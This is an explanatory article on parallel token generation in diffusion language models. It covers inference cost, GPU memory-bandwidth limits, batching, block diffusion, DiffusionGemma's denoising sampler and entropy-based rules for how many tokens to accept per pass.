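# Parallel token generation in diffusion language models: inference cost, latency and hardware use

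## Why does writing one token at a time leave a chip mostly idle?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's DiffusionGemma has about 262,000. Most language models use autoregressive (AR) decoding, writing one token at a time from left to right, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones. A diffusion language model, such as DiffusionGemma, learns to restore corrupted text. It starts from a block of random or blank tokens and refines many positions at once over several rounds. Its main attraction is speed, because an AR model writing for one person leaves idle almost all the arithmetic capacity of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models.

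### How an AR model writes a reply

One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. The network is usually a transformer, a stack of similar layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of learned values, the weights. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation*, write the probability of a reply of T tokens, given a prompt X, as a product:

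P(y₁, …, y_T | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, X)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens chosen before it, so a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 passes through the model, one after another, and generation time grows in proportion to the reply's length.

Serving software avoids rerunning the network over the whole text for every new token by storing results it can reuse. Attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on other tokens, computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the result. In an AR model a token looks only backwards, so its key and value stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. According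 to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, writing n tokens takes attention work on the order of n³ without the cache and n² with it.

A request therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the reply one token per pass, reading the cache and adding one entry to it each time.

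### What each pass has to fetch

A GPU's arithmetic units work on data held in fast on-chip memory, which is far too small to hold a language model's weights. The H100, NVIDIA's widely used data-centre GPU, has 50 megabytes of shared on-chip cache (NVIDIA, 2022), while an 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight takes up 8 gigabytes. The weights therefore stay in the GPU's main memory, and the chip has to read them again on every pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for any one token, so only that part has to be read. In DiffusionGemma, it is 3.8 billion of 25.2 billion parameters.

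The KV cache makes the same trip. Its size in bytes, for one request with numbers stored at two bytes each, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values, and heads are the parallel copies of attention inside a layer. Llama 3 8B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers in each of its 32 layers, which comes to about 131 kilobytes per token of text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, work this out as 537 megabytes at 4,096 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000. The larger figure exceeds the model's own weights, which take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

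In autoregressive (AR) decoding for one request, the chip moves 8 gigabytes or more to produce a single token. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, discards it, and loads it from memory again a few milliseconds later.

### The roofline model

Engineers describe this imbalance with the roofline model, which compares two limits on how fast a piece of work can run. One is the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The other is its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can load. Which of them binds depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves:

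attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two limits meet at the ridge point, the intensity equal to the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. Work below this intensity is memory-bound, so its speed rises and falls with bandwidth and faster arithmetic would not help. Work above it is compute-bound and would not speed up with faster memory.

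*LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) applies this analysis to each layer of Llama 2 7B on an NVIDIA A6000, with 2,048 tokens of text and 16-bit numbers. During prefill, the layers that hold the weights perform between 1,024 and 1,215 operations per byte, because the chip loads each weight once and uses it for all 2,048 tokens. Those layers can run at the A6000's full rate of 155 trillion operations per second. During decode, the same layers perform one operation per byte, because the chip loads each two-byte weight for just one multiplication and one addition. This limits them to 768 billion operations per second, about 0.5% of the full rate.

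The same sum for a newer chip shows what it means in tokens. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second and its peak rate with 8-bit numbers as 3,958 trillion operations per second. The second figure carries an asterisk. As Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, spells out, it assumes sparsity, a scheme in which the chip skips weights that are zero, and without it the rate is half as high. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight then faces two very different ceilings:

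- **Bandwidth.** Each pass loads 8 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 milliseconds. The chip can complete about 420 passes per second, and so write at most 420 tokens per second for one request.
- **Arithmetic.** Each token needs about 16 billion operations, two per weight. At 1,979 trillion operations per second, the chip could compute some 124,000 tokens per second.

The compute ceiling is almost 300 times the bandwidth ceiling. In roofline terms, the work has an intensity of 2 operations per byte and the chip's ridge point is about 590, so the arithmetic units can be busy for at most about a third of one percent of the time. Reading the cache lowers the bandwidth ceiling further, to about 390 tokens per second with 4,096 tokens of context and about 130 with 128,000.

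### What measurements show

Measured utilisation is about as low as the theory predicts. *Optimus* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on serving diffusion models, reports that utilisation fell below 1% when the AR model Qwen-8B ran on an A100, the H100's predecessor, with only a few requests in each batch. The roofline calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.65% for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and 16-bit weights.

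Newer hardware has made the mismatch worse. From the A100 to the H100, the peak 16-bit rate without sparsity roughly tripled, from 312 to about 990 trillion operations per second, while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6 times. The ridge point therefore nearly doubled, but the intensity of AR decoding stayed at about 1 operation per byte.

Memory bandwidth explains only part of the time per token on a fast chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed AR models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, one request at a time, with 16-bit weights. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the speed that peak bandwidth allows on the L4, a cheap card with slow memory, but 27% on the H100. Each token took 14.8 milliseconds on the H100, and would have taken less than 5 if bandwidth were the only limit.

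Chen traced some of the shortfall to launch overhead. The computer's ordinary processor has to start each of the many small operations in a pass, and a fast GPU can finish one before the next is started. When Chen recorded the sequence of operations and replayed it as a unit, the H100's time per token fell to 11.8 milliseconds, while the L4's barely moved. That closed less than a third of the gap on the H100, so other delays remain unexplained. The tests also used plain PyTorch, where a production service would use a tuned engine. The 420 tokens per second in the worked example is therefore best read as an upper limit, and real software may fall well short of it. The arithmetic units sit idle whether they are waiting on memory or on launches. Both delays come mostly from running a pass at all, and an AR model produces only one token per request in each pass.

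### Batching

The standard remedy is to process many requests in each pass. With a batch of 32, the chip loads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of all 32 replies, so it does 32 times as much arithmetic per byte of weights. Older servers kept a fixed batch until its longest reply ended. Continuous batching, now the norm, replaces finished replies with waiting requests at every step, which keeps the batch large even though replies differ in length.

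The effect of batching on speed depends on which of three measures is used. Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the reply begin, which prefill largely determines once the request reaches the chip. Per-user speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives after that. Total throughput is the number of tokens per second that the chip produces for all requests together. Published results often mix up these measures, and Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, list inconsistent metrics among the main obstacles to comparing diffusion models with AR ones.

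Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a guide for developers using DiffusionGemma, states the effect of batching in its simplest form: a token takes nearly as long to generate for one user as for 256 grouped together. That holds for the weights. Each request also brings its own KV cache, however, and the chip has to read all of the caches at every step. As long as the chip remains memory-bound, the shortest possible step is

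step time = (batch size × cache per request + weights) ÷ bandwidth

which is the estimate that How To Scale Your Model recommends for small batches. Applied to the H100 example, with Llama 3 8B's cache and 4,096 tokens of context in every request, it gives these limits:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Total throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 ms | 390 | 390 |
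| 8 | 3.7 ms | 270 | 2,200 |
| 32 | 7.5 ms | 130 | 4,300 |
| 128 | 22.9 ms | 44 | 5,600 |

As the batch grows, total throughput rises steeply and then flattens, because by 128 requests the chip spends most of each step reading caches. Each user's speed falls throughout. The batch cannot grow much beyond 128 requests, because their caches and the weights already take up 77 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. It would take nearly 300 requests for the arithmetic to last as long as loading the weights, and their caches would fill about 158 gigabytes.

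Shorter contexts reduce the problem, as do designs with smaller caches. The textbook chapter estimates throughput for Llama 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with contexts of 8,192 tokens. At a batch of 240, the theoretical limit is 964 tokens per second with the model's original cache and 4,529 with a cache one-fifth the size, though neither batch would fit in the eight chips' memory. The smaller cache comes from having several attention heads share one set of keys and values, as many newer models do.

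The first few extra requests add little time to each step. When Chen went from one request to four on the H100, using the replay method, each step took 1.25 times as long and total throughput rose 3.2-fold. Wei and colleagues found that adding requests on the A100 raised throughput almost in proportion while latency hardly changed. The chip neared saturation only at around 512 requests, more than most services can keep running at once. For an operator with plenty of traffic, AR decoding is therefore much more economical than it appears from single-request figures.

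Batching doesn't make an individual request faster than it would be alone, because each token still depends on the one before it and needs a full pass. In Chen's test, each user's speed fell from about 85 tokens per second to 68 as the other three requests joined. A 10,000-token reply from the model in the worked example would take at least 24 seconds on an otherwise empty H100.

Slow generation used to matter less. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* describes a time when 10 tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, was fast enough. Models now reason at length before they answer, or work through long chains of steps as agents, and much of what they write has no human reader to keep pace with. A service with few users at a given moment also has too few requests to form a batch, but still pays for the idle chip.

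The remaining way to use the spare arithmetic capacity is to produce several tokens of the same reply in each pass. Speculative decoding does this for autoregressive (AR) models by drafting tokens with little computation and checking them together. DiffusionGemma computes 256 positions of one user's text in a pass, where a batched AR server would compute one position for each of 256 users.

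## How does a diffusion language model write many tokens at once?

A diffusion language model can write many tokens of one reply in a single pass because, unlike an AR model, it learns to take a text in which some tokens are missing or wrong and predict the right token at every position at once. Its training examples range from lightly damaged text to text with nothing left of the original. When nothing is left, repairing the text means writing a new one, which the model does in stages, with several passes over the same positions.

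### Corruption and restoration

A diffusion model has a forward process, which turns clean text into noise, and a reverse process, which turns noise back into text. The forward process follows a fixed random rule and uses no neural network. Software picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and corrupts each token independently with a probability that rises with t, from intact text at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. A neural network learns the reverse process from pairs of corrupted and original text. Any document can supply such pairs, because the original text is the correct output.

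The scheme comes from image generation, where noise means small random changes to the pixels. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies halfway between "ferry" and "noon". Some early text models converted each token into a list of numbers, added noise to the numbers and rounded the result back to the nearest token. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that real tokens fill only a tiny part of the space of possible lists, so generation often drifted into empty regions, where rounding gave unrelated words. Newer methods have revived the approach, but mainstream diffusion language models corrupt the tokens themselves.

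Diffusion language models corrupt text with one of two kinds of noise. Masking replaces a token with a special blank, and uniform noise replaces it with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. With half its words corrupted, "The ferry leaves at noon today" might become "The ___ leaves ___ ___ today" under masking and "The violin leaves seven under today" under uniform noise.

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, uses masking. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, drew a random t for each training text, masked each token with probability t, and trained the network to minimise

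loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(original token at position i | corrupted text)

where the sum runs over the masked positions only. The logarithm is close to zero when the network gives the original token a probability near 1, and strongly negative when it gives a low one. The factor 1/t makes up for the number of blanks. A text with a tenth of its tokens masked adds a tenth as many terms to the sum as a fully masked one, so each term counts ten times as much.

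Averaged over all noise levels, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model finds real text. Researchers can therefore compare diffusion and AR models by perplexity, the standard score for predicting unseen text, where lower is better. The perplexity computed for a diffusion model is also an upper bound, so the true value may be somewhat lower.

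DiffusionGemma uses uniform noise. For a block of C tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the forward process is

P(xₜ | x₀) = ∏ᵢ [ κₜ · δ(xₜⁱ, x₀ⁱ) + (1 − κₜ) · 1/V ], for i = 1 to C

Here x₀ⁱ is the original token at position i, and xₜⁱ is the token there after corruption. The symbol δ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ, and κₜ falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. Each token survives with probability κₜ. Otherwise, the software replaces it with a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. At κₜ = 0.5, a block of 256 tokens contains about 128 random ones. With a vocabulary of 262,000, the chance that a particular wrong token appears at a given position is then about 1 in 524,000.

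The training loss for uniform noise covers all 256 positions, including the undamaged ones. Austin, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* that a mask marks the place that needs filling, whereas a random token looks like any other. With uniform noise, the network therefore has to identify which tokens are wrong as well as predict the correct ones.

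To generate text, the software starts from pure noise and asks the network for the clean text. It doesn't accept the whole prediction. It moves from noise level t to a slightly lower level s, using for each position the rule

p(xₛ | xₜ) = Σ q(xₛ | xₜ, x₀) · p(x₀ | xₜ)

where the sum runs over every token that x₀ could be. The term p(x₀ | xₜ) is the network's prediction of the original token. The term q follows from the forward process: it gives the probability of each state at level s for a token that began as x₀ and has become xₜ. Under masking, the rule becomes very simple. A blank stays blank with probability s/t, and otherwise takes the predicted token.

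Suppose a masked model writes 32 tokens in four passes, at noise levels 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each pass predicts every remaining blank. After the first pass, the software keeps about 8 predictions and turns the other 24 back into blanks. It leaves 16 blanks after the second pass, 8 after the third and none after the fourth. The software chooses which predictions to keep at random, but Nie and colleagues found that keeping the model's most confident predictions works better. The number of passes is a setting, so the model could also write 320 tokens in four passes, though fewer passes generally mean worse text.

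### Blanks that stay and random tokens that change

In masked diffusion, each position is either blank or final. Once the software keeps a prediction, later passes treat it as clean text and build on it, even if it is wrong. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola et al., 2026) attributes this to the forward process, which never turns a blank back into a word, so training contains no examples of revision.

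This is only the default. A sampler, the software that turns predictions into text, can also turn some filled positions back into blanks and predict them again with more context around them. This is called remasking. Kuleshov and colleagues measured its effect with MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. With remasking, the score rose from 0.40 at 1,024 passes to 0.66 at 4,096, while an AR model scored 0.76. That is too many passes for fast generation, so the result is evidence that revision improves the text but little evidence about speed.

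Under uniform noise, any token in the input might be an error, so the network predicts every position again in every pass and can overwrite a word it chose earlier. This flexibility has a drawback in training. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexity, while uniform-noise models need fewer passes and are easier to steer.

However, perplexity may not be the right measure. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, at 1.7 billion parameters, the uniform-noise model beat both the masked and the AR model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, despite its worse perplexity. One test at a small size doesn't establish which type of noise is better, but it weakens the case for choosing masking on perplexity alone.

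### From translation to general language models

Drafting a whole text and then refining it predates the use of diffusion in language models. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to earlier work on parallel generation, including *Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019), a method for machine translation. *Mask-Predict* trained a network to fill in any subset of the words in a translation. To translate, the network began with every word masked, predicted them all, then repeatedly masked the words it had predicted with the lowest probability and predicted them again.

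In one example, translating a German sentence took three passes. The first gave "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November". The software then masked 8 of the 12 tokens, and the network predicted them again, which removed the repetition. Finally, the software masked the 4 least certain tokens, and the third pass gave "The withdrawal of French combat troops was completed on November 20th". Two of those four tokens came from the first pass, so this early method could already revise tokens it had kept.

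In English-to-German translation, the network scored 27.0 with ten passes on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 27.7 for a comparable AR model. Fewer passes gave a threefold speed-up but lowered the score by about 2 points. The network also had to predict the length of the translation before writing it, because the length determined how many blanks it started with.

In 2021, Austin and colleagues at Google put such methods into a common mathematical framework called D3PM. For each step of corruption, a table gives the probability that each token turns into each other token. Masking and uniform noise correspond to different tables. AR generation is a special case in which the corruption masks tokens one at a time from the end of the text, so the reverse process fills them in from left to right.

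In tests on 256-character strings from Wikipedia, the masking model with 1,000 passes needed at most 1.45 bits per character (fewer is better), compared with 1.61 for uniform noise and 1.23 for an AR transformer. With 20 passes, the masking model's figure rose only to 1.56. This was still clearly worse than the AR transformer, but the masking model was faster, writing a string in 0.08 seconds compared with 0.36 for the transformer.

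That gap narrowed in 2024, which Kuleshov and colleagues call a turning point. Several groups simplified the masked objective to the form LLaDA later used, and their small models began to match AR models of similar size. In 2025 Nie and colleagues scaled masked diffusion to 8 billion parameters with LLaDA, which they trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found broadly competitive with Llama 3 8B. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces iLLaDA, another 8-billion-parameter masked model trained from scratch.

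### Why whole-sequence diffusion recomputes everything

LLaDA and iLLaDA use attention in both directions over the entire text, so every token can draw on those after it as well as those before it. This helps the model keep the text consistent, but it rules out an ordinary KV cache, which relies on keys and values that stay the same as the text grows. In a fully bidirectional model, filling one blank changes the keys and values of every other token, including those in the prompt, so the software has to recompute them all at the next pass.

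With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a reply of 256 tokens and 12 denoising steps, a whole-sequence diffusion model processes all 4,352 positions 12 times, or about 52,000 position computations. An autoregressive model with a cache needs about 4,350. The diffusion model makes far fewer passes, but most of its computation is repeated work on the unchanged prompt.

A second difficulty is that the number of positions must be fixed before a whole-sequence model starts. Nie and colleagues made the length a setting and trained LLaDA to fill any leftover space with end-of-text tokens, which the software then removes. Their software could also generate a reply in blocks from left to right, but this alone did not make a cache possible because the network's attention still ran in both directions over the whole sequence.

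### Block diffusion

Block diffusion solves both problems by combining the two ways of writing. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, divide a text into B blocks and write its probability as

log p(x) = Σ log p(block b | all blocks before b), for b = 1 to B

This is the AR formula with blocks in place of tokens. The model writes the blocks in order and uses diffusion inside each one. A token can attend to its own block and earlier blocks, but not to later ones. Finished blocks therefore never depend on text that is still changing, so the software can cache their keys and values. The reply can be any length because the model keeps adding blocks until it writes an end marker.

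The keys and values from the denoising steps aren't useful to cache because the network computed them from noisy text. Once a block is clean, the software runs one more pass over it and stores the new keys and values. With the same prompt and reply as before, the model processes the prompt once (4,096 positions), the block 12 times (3,072) and the finished block once more (256). The total is about 7,400 position computations, down from 52,000 but still about 70% more than the AR model needs.

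A block size of one gives an AR model, and a block as long as the text gives whole-sequence diffusion. Arriola and colleagues tested one-token blocks, where the diffusion and AR objectives are mathematically equivalent. Yet on a standard collection of English sentences, the diffusion model's perplexity was up to 25.56, against 22.88 for the AR model. They traced the difference to noisy training. Random masking hides about half the tokens on average, so each training step learns from about half as many tokens as in AR training. When they masked every token, the perplexity fell to 22.88. This form of the fix applies only to one-token blocks, but it shows that part of diffusion's disadvantage came from how researchers trained it.

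The method also has limits of its own. *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that a model must finish each block before it starts the next, which restricts both speed and the freedom to edit text at arbitrary positions. The choice of block size varies widely. Kuleshov and colleagues say that developers often pick one that brings the arithmetic per byte of memory traffic close to what the chip can sustain. They compare three families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

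| | LLaDA | DiffusionGemma | NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Masking | Uniform | Masking |
| Block size | 32 tokens | 256 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Revision inside a block | Remasking or extra training | Built in | Remasking or extra training |
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Gemma 4 26B | Mistral and Nemotron models |
| Parameters | 8 to 100 billion | 26 billion | 3 to 35 billion |

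### How DiffusionGemma writes a block

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, by converting Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive mixture-of-experts model. The developers first trained the model to restore corrupted blocks of 256 tokens. A second stage improved its answers and reduced the number of steps through distillation, which trains a model to match the result of many passes in only a few. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original model's training.

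The same weights serve two purposes, as the engineers who added the model to vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, explain in vLLM's *DiffusionGemma*. In encoder mode, each token attends only to earlier ones, and the pass writes to the KV cache. In decoder mode, the 256 positions of the block, which Google calls a canvas, attend to one another in both directions and read the cache without adding to it. A reply then takes shape as follows:

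1. The model processes the prompt in encoder mode and fills the cache.
2. The software fills the canvas with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
3. The model runs in decoder mode and produces, for each of the 256 positions, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws a candidate token for each position.
4. The software keeps the candidates at the positions where the model is most confident, up to a fixed budget of total uncertainty, and replaces all the others with fresh random tokens.
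5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the text passes a stopping test or the model has made 48 denoising steps.
6. The model processes the finished block once more in encoder mode. This commits the block and adds its keys and values to the cache, and the next canvas begins.

Confidence here means low entropy. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary, and is zero when a single token has all of it. In the first steps, entropy is high at almost every position, so only a few positions qualify. Their tokens provide context for predicting nearby ones, so more positions qualify at each step. The software also lowers the temperature setting from 0.8 towards 0.4 as the steps proceed, which sharpens the probabilities and makes the choice of tokens less varied.

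The network predicts all 256 positions again at each step, so it can replace a candidate token that it kept earlier. The tokens become final only when the block is committed at the end, and later blocks cannot change them.

DiffusionGemma uses self-conditioning to keep much of what the model had worked out when most of the canvas is replaced with random tokens. After each step, the software computes an average at each position of the vectors that represent all possible tokens, weighting each vector by the probability the model gave its token. If the model had put 60% on "river" and 40% on "lake", the average would lie between their two vectors. A small network of 7.8 million parameters processes this average and adds it to the next step's input. A position that now holds a random token therefore still carries the previous prediction, including the alternatives that the model had not ruled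 out.

Because committed text goes into the cache just as it does for an AR model, vLLM can reuse the cached start of a prompt across requests without special handling. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, with some loss of quality compared with the original Gemma 4.

### When the model stops

A block can finish early only if the most likely token at every position is the same as at the previous step and the mean entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005. If all positions were equally certain, an entropy that low would mean each had more than 99.9% of its probability on one token. When a block finishes early, the software commits the most likely tokens, not the randomly drawn candidates.

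The average block needs about 12 steps, a quarter of the maximum. Counting the extra pass that commits the block, the model generates about 20 tokens per forward pass. The number of steps depends on the task. In Google DeepMind's tests with the model reasoning before it answered, the average was about 9 steps on GSM8K and 17 on competitive programming problems from Codeforces.

Low entropy means the model assigns high probability to its predictions, but they can still be wrong. Before the second stage of training, a limit of 48 steps often caused the model to repeat one token in a loop. The repetition was easy to predict, so entropy fell sharply and the stopping rule ended the block early, leaving worthless text. The second stage removed most of these failures, though Google DeepMind lists occasional stuttering as a known fault of the released model.

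### An invented example and a real one

The following table illustrates the mechanism with a made-up example that uses a block of eight tokens instead of 256 and treats whole words as tokens. The prompt is "Where do swallows go in winter?" For simplicity, the software always draws the model's best guess as the candidate.

| Step | Canvas going in | Best guess coming out | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
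| 1 | lamp seven under fig quorum blue Tuesday of | They fly south Africa and and in winter | They, south, in |
| 2 | They oak south nine crumb melt in if | They fly south Africa and return in spring | They, fly, Africa, return, in, spring |
| 3 | They fly velvet Africa clock return in spring | They fly to Africa and return in spring | All eight |
| 4 | They fly to Africa and return in spring | They fly to Africa and return in spring | Stop and commit |

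The software keeps "south" after step 1. At step 2 the word fits poorly before "Africa", so the model's confidence in it falls and the software replaces it with a random token. At step 3 the model puts "to" there. A masked model without remasking would have had to keep "south" and write the rest of the sentence around it. Step 4 changes nothing and entropy is low, so the software ends the block.

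Google DeepMind gives an example of such a revision. The prompt asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, writing from left to right, opened with −1, then reached the correct −25 in its working and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 early on, but changed it to −15 at the next step and then to −25 as it filled in the working later in the canvas. It finished in five steps. The developers chose this example and switched off the reasoning that both models can do before answering, so it shows how revision works but not how often it helps. The revision also depended on the answer and the working being in the same canvas, because the software would have committed the answer before starting the next one.

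## Why can the model not settle the whole block in one pass?

A denoising step predicts each position separately, so the choice of one token can't depend on the others chosen in the same pass. Each token may be plausible on its own while the combination makes no sense.

Suppose two neighbouring positions must name a city, and the text so far makes New York and Los Angeles equally likely. Even a perfect network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the second. Drawing each word separately produces New York, Los Angeles, New Angeles and Los York equally often, so half the pairs are invalid. With ten such pairs in a block, all ten would be valid about once in a thousand tries (1 in 2¹⁰). An AR model avoids this problem because it chooses the second word after writing the first.

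### A cost that even a perfect network pays

Total correlation measures how strongly a group of tokens depend on one another:

C = Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here H(yᵢ) is the entropy of the token at position i taken alone, and the last term is the entropy of the whole group. If the tokens are independent, C is zero. In the city example, each word has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The pair also has two equally likely outcomes, so its entropy is the same, and C = 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

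*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a limit on quality. It measures error by KL divergence, which is zero when a model produces texts with exactly the probabilities they have in the real data. The error is at least the sum, over all passes, of the average total correlation of the tokens written in each pass. Better training can't remove this error, because it remains even when every individual prediction is perfect.

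The size of the limit depends on the task. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero, because the prompt fixes every item, so a perfect network could do it in one pass. When the task is to replace one randomly chosen item, the total correlation approaches 1 as the list grows. For shuffling, it grows without limit, even when the software writes only two items per pass. Kang and colleagues' formulas imply that a perfect network shuffling ten items in one pass would produce a valid order about once in 2,800 tries. It would succeed 25% of the time at two items per pass and every time at one item per pass.

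### The entropy-bounded rule

The software can't calculate C while it writes, because the network gives probabilities for single tokens and never for combinations. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, replaced it with an upper limit that the software can calculate. A group of tokens is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member, so

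C ≤ Σ H(yᵢ) − max H(yᵢ)

The rule sorts the positions from most to least certain and accepts as many as it can while the right-hand side stays within a budget. The last position accepted always has the largest entropy, so the software can accept the next position as long as the summed entropy of those already accepted is within the budget. The first position always qualifies, so every pass accepts at least one.

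DiffusionGemma uses this rule with a budget of 0.1. In the city example, both words have an entropy of 0.69. The software accepts one of them, say "New", which takes the sum to 0.69. That is above the budget, so it accepts no more words in this pass and replaces the other word with a random token. On the next pass, the network has "New" as input and gives "York" a probability close to 1, so the software accepts "York" too, producing a valid pair in two passes.

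With an entropy budget of 0.1, the software can accept only a few tokens per pass unless the network is nearly certain of them. If the network gives 99% probability to its first choice at every position and 1% to one alternative, each position has an entropy of 0.056 and the software accepts two tokens per pass. At 99.9% it accepts 13, and at 99.99% it accepts 98. Training that makes the network more certain therefore reduces the number of passes.

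The rule can also take more passes than necessary, because it treats all uncertainty as possible dependence. Ten independent city pairs need only two passes in principle, one for all the first words and one for all the second words. Under the rule they take 11, because each pass can accept only one uncertain word along with the words that earlier choices have settled. An AR model would take 20 passes.

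Ben-Hamu and colleagues tested the rule on LLaDA and on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model, using standard mathematics and programming problems. They report two to three times fewer passes than with one token per pass, at the same accuracy. The saving can look larger when the space for output is much longer than the answer. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Dream went from 512 passes to 85, a sixfold reduction, while its accuracy slipped from 58.8% to 58%. But the answers were only about 50 tokens long, and many of the passes filled the unused space after them. When the software wrote in blocks of 64 tokens and stopped at the end of the answer, the number of passes fell from 65 to 21, a threefold reduction.

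The rule limits only the error that comes from dependence between tokens, so it doesn't help when the network is confident and wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, compared DiffusionGemma's entropy when it accepted tokens with whether its answers were correct, using 100 generations for each kind of task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lowest-entropy third of answers were all correct, compared with 67% and 62% of the other two thirds. On short factual questions, entropy was unrelated to correctness. This may be because a slip in a calculation tends to make the model less certain of later tokens, whereas nothing else in a short answer conflicts with a misremembered date. However, the study used only 20 prompts per task, and the factual result is based on nine errors.

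High entropy can still be a sign that the model lacks information it needs. *LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that writes several lines of text at once and holds back any token whose entropy is too high. In one chain of sums, a line needed a result from the line above. On a fixed schedule, the model reached the step that used this result three rounds too early, copied a wrong digit and gave a wrong answer after 14 rounds. With the entropy test, it waited and gave the right answer after 20 rounds, compared with 41 when writing one token at a time.

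### How few passes could be enough?

Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*, proved a limit on the number of passes for a close relative of the entropy-bounded rule. The software goes through the blank positions in random order and accepts tokens until their summed entropy exceeds a threshold. For a text of L tokens, the average number of passes T satisfies

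E[T] ≤ 4 (H/ε + 1)(log₂ L + 1) + 1

where H is the entropy of the whole text and ε is the error allowed, measured by KL divergence. Length enters only through a logarithm, so the limit depends mainly on how uncertain the text is. A long but predictable reply could need few passes, and the software doesn't have to know in advance how predictable it is.

The formula describes growth and predicts actual pass counts poorly. For a block of 256 tokens it never falls below 37 passes, whereas DiffusionGemma averages about 12. The proof also assumes a perfect network and depends on the random order, while DiffusionGemma sorts positions by entropy. Cai and Li show that a sorted rule can fail badly for some kinds of data, because even when each pass stays within its budget, small errors can add up over many passes until the total is comparable to the entropy of the text. Their proof covers masked models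 that never revise a token, so it doesn't settle how DiffusionGemma would behave.

Revision matters a great deal in theory. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, treat producing a text as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates arranged in layers. The number of layers, d, is the fewest steps in which a parallel computer could do the work. They prove that a diffusion model can do it in d passes by writing out the results of one layer in each pass. An AR model that writes out its working needs steps in proportion to the total number of gates.

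If a model can't overwrite its tokens, all the intermediate results stay in the text, so a circuit with 100 layers of 1,000 gates would fill 100,000 positions. A model that can overwrite them needs only 1,007 positions, 1,000 for one layer and 7 for a counter, but it takes one extra pass.

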